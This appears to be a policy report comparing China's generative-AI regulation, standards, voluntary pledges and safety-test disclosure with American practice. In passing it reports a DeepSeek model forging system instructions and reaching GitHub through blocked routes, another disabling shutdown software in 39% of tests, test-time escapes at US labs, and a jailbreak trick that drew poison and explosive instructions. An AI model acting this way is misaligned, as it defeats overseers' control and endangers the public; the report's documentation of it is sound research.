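China's registration rule for generative AI comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued in 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the rule covers services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to include almost any chatbot. The provider must register its model and show that it upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects people's rights, and is transparent and reliable enough.

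Before a Chinese company submits a new chatbot to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), it checks the training data and the chatbot's answers against GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025. The standard lists 31 categories of risk and sets numerical targets. It is officially only a recommendation, but it gives concrete criteria for the assessment.

The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* describes the next stage, based on what insiders told the Financial Times in 2024. Officials ask the chatbot a series of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and inspect the training data and safety procedures. The company must also compile thousands of sensitive keywords and questions and update the list weekly. The chatbot can refuse no more than 5% of questions in the safety tests, so the company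 cannot pass by having it refuse every awkward one. But it must reliably avoid a few subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. An employee of a Hangzhou company said the tests took months of trial and error.

Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, the company then has to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated. If the chatbot acts as a companion, it also falls under rules on human-like interaction services that took effect on 15 July 2026. These ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. The company must report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities but not to the public, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

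The company does not have to measure at any stage how much the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The assessment also comes just before the public launch, too late to prevent escapes during testing like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Guidance, pledges and a sample framework

The Chinese state deals with AI risks such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control mainly through guidance. The standards committee TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers both risks, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024. Version 2.0 followed a year later and graded risks on five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

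TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced. The new version covers agents much more extensively. OhmyNews describes an annex under which every agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person would approve risky operations, and the agent would lose its credentials when retired. The framework's concept of AI risk is broader than the American one, since it includes both threats to the state's ideology and supply cutoffs caused by foreign export controls.

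None of this is compulsory, but the law professor Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use version 3.0 of the framework as a benchmark. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, which shape industry rules and finally company practice. Developers can therefore read it as a preview of what the state may later require. Some developers may also have influenced it, because the 26 organisations that drafted it include companies.

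In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the state-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The commitments resemble the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 more than the thresholds in a safety framework.

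China has a framework with thresholds, but it came from a state-backed non-profit rather than a large commercial developer. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and published it in July 2025 as an example for others. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for more protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. In biology, for example, a model crosses the red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread.

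This is recognisably the design that METR and Anthropic introduced in 2023. It could enter Chinese standards through the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who, AI Safety in China reports, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. They argue that thresholds and regular tests would fit the prevention and early-warning phases of China's emergency system, which already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

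The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommended dangerous-capability tests and preset thresholds before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, though the report does not represent their employers' positions.

### Four practices in China and the United States

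In the newest count of what Chinese developers publish, SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

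The 3.6% figure makes Chinese developers look worse than they probably are. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that published thorough tests of its flagship and then released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%. The period covered also begins two years before anyone had written a safety framework, and there is no equivalent figure for American developers. An earlier survey by Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, counted companies instead of releases and found that only three of thirteen had published risk evaluation results.

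Chinese developers publish technical papers, some of which frankly describe misbehaving agents. DeepSeek has disclosed that a model tried to forge system instructions, brought down internal systems and reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though the company had blocked other routes to it. Moonshot admitted that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training.

Outside evaluation is more common than the few published results suggest, but much of it is official. Apart from the compulsory assessment, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, runs safety tests that companies can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It has also evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and judged two of them high-risk. One of its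 concerns was how often a non-professional could get complete attack code. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes mainly represented China abroad and did not appear equipped to test frontier models.

Independent testers usually get no special access. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested a DeepSeek model through the interface available to any paying customer. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when it was warned of the shutdown, but in only 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times article *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls such a public assessment by a Chinese group unusual.

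| Practice | Leading US developers | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Most have one | None from the three that promised one at Seoul; a sample from Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Tests for severe risks | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish results; others are less consistent | DeepSeek has reportedly run some without publishing them |
| Model documentation | Model cards, usually with safety results | Technical papers, seldom with safety results |
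| Outside evaluation | Voluntary, sometimes before release; evaluators inside Anthropic since October 2026 | Compulsory for public services, mainly on content; optional CAICT tests; outsiders test released models |

Not all American developers do better. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* found that only three of the seven companies it assessed reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. xAI was among the four that did not.

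### Whether practice follows the rules

Where the state makes demands, Chinese developers have worked to meet them. ByteDance built a system that replaces problematic answers in real time. A laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not designed to satisfy Chinese officials.

Some evidence indicates that the same developers took less care elsewhere. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that researchers at the China Media Project used a simple trick in English to get instructions for making poisons and explosives from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before. These were informal tests by one group, but they suggest that passing the state's assessment did not make a model hard to misuse.

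In the SemiAnalysis count, Chinese developers published hardly any results even from tests of harmful answers, refusals and privacy, which overlap heavily with what the state requires companies to check when they offer a public chatbot. They must therefore be running many tests that they don't publish. The count seems to support the second half of the claim, that developers are silent where the state makes no demands, but their silence about biological weapons is weak evidence that they never test for them. Chinese rules require companies to satisfy officials, but the assessment doesn't require them to inform the public.

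Some companies have also done more than the rules require. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, and it described its agents' misbehaviour although no law obliged it to. In autumn 2026 AI Safety in China reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks. These steps may have anticipated new rules. In May three government bodies, including the CAC, had issued a policy that called on developers to better detect and stop improper behaviour by agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If developers start publishing or expanding their agent tests only once that standard is close, the case for state rules will be much stronger.

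### Weaker models, open weights and private reports

Less dangerous models were a reasonable explanation in 2023 for why Chinese developers published less about severe risks, but that explanation is now much weaker. In June 2026 Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. The same month *Red Lines* (2026), an American national security report, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Being behind the leader is also a poor reason to have no safety framework, because Anthropic wrote its first one when its best model was Claude 2, which these Chinese models have long since overtaken.

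Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, which makes parts of a safety framework hard to apply. A company cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Outsiders can, however, test the model without asking permission. Open release might explain why a Chinese company would not copy Anthropic's rules on filtering and access, but it does not explain a lack of published pre-release tests, since the company can still decide at that stage whether to release the weights. Open release also does not prevent a company from writing a framework, as Meta wrote one while releasing open models.

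Chinese developers may privately give officials information that American developers would put in a model card. Z.ai used to publish a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only those already public. According to Colville, the list later disappeared from the company's website, which now says that future findings will appear through state databases. California also keeps incident reports confidential, but American developers publish much more voluntarily. It is unknown how much Chinese officials learn about severe risks, and they may not have asked for much. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

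### The Seoul signatories

Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI never published the safety frameworks they had promised under the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, didn't publish frameworks either. Eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish. If those failures had been random, all three Chinese companies would have been among them only about 5% of the time, so something about their situation probably made the promise easier to ignore.

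Signing does not seem to have made the companies more open in other ways. Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming of the Chinese developers about its agents, although it did not sign and received an F in the AI Safety Index. Colville considers MiniMax, which did sign, the most opaque. Z.ai's staged release counts in the signatories' favour, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

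The authorities Chinese developers depend on also give little weight to foreign pledges, so the developers had little to gain at home by joining Amodei, Altman and Musk when they backed a slower pace in September 2026. An editorial in the state-run China Daily called the move a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

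### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? The months of official testing and the weekly keyword lists came with the state's assessment. DeepSeek's reported tests for self-replication and the Shanghai framework came before any binding rule on severe risks, which China still lacks.

2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? On political content they do, as the Fudan scores indicate, although OpenAI differs from ByteDance in much besides Chinese law. On severe risks, no Chinese company is under a binding rule, and the ones that made a promise at Seoul behaved much like the ones that did not.

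3. Whose wording did the others copy? The assessment repeats the state's own language about socialist values. The alliance's commitments largely mirror promises that companies had already made abroad, and the Shanghai framework follows the thresholds of American developers. Foreign industry norms have therefore reached Chinese documents faster than they have changed what Chinese companies publish.

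4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? Companies accept months of delay to pass the assessment because they cannot legally launch without it. There is no comparable evidence for voluntary precautions. Z.ai gave up some speed by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, but it still released the model.

5. What happens when the pressure ends? State pressure has grown since 2023, so nobody has seen content controls without it. DeepSeek offers a small test of voluntary pledges. It signed in 2024 and was absent from the 2025 update, but in 2026 it still disclosed more about its agents' failures than its competitors did.
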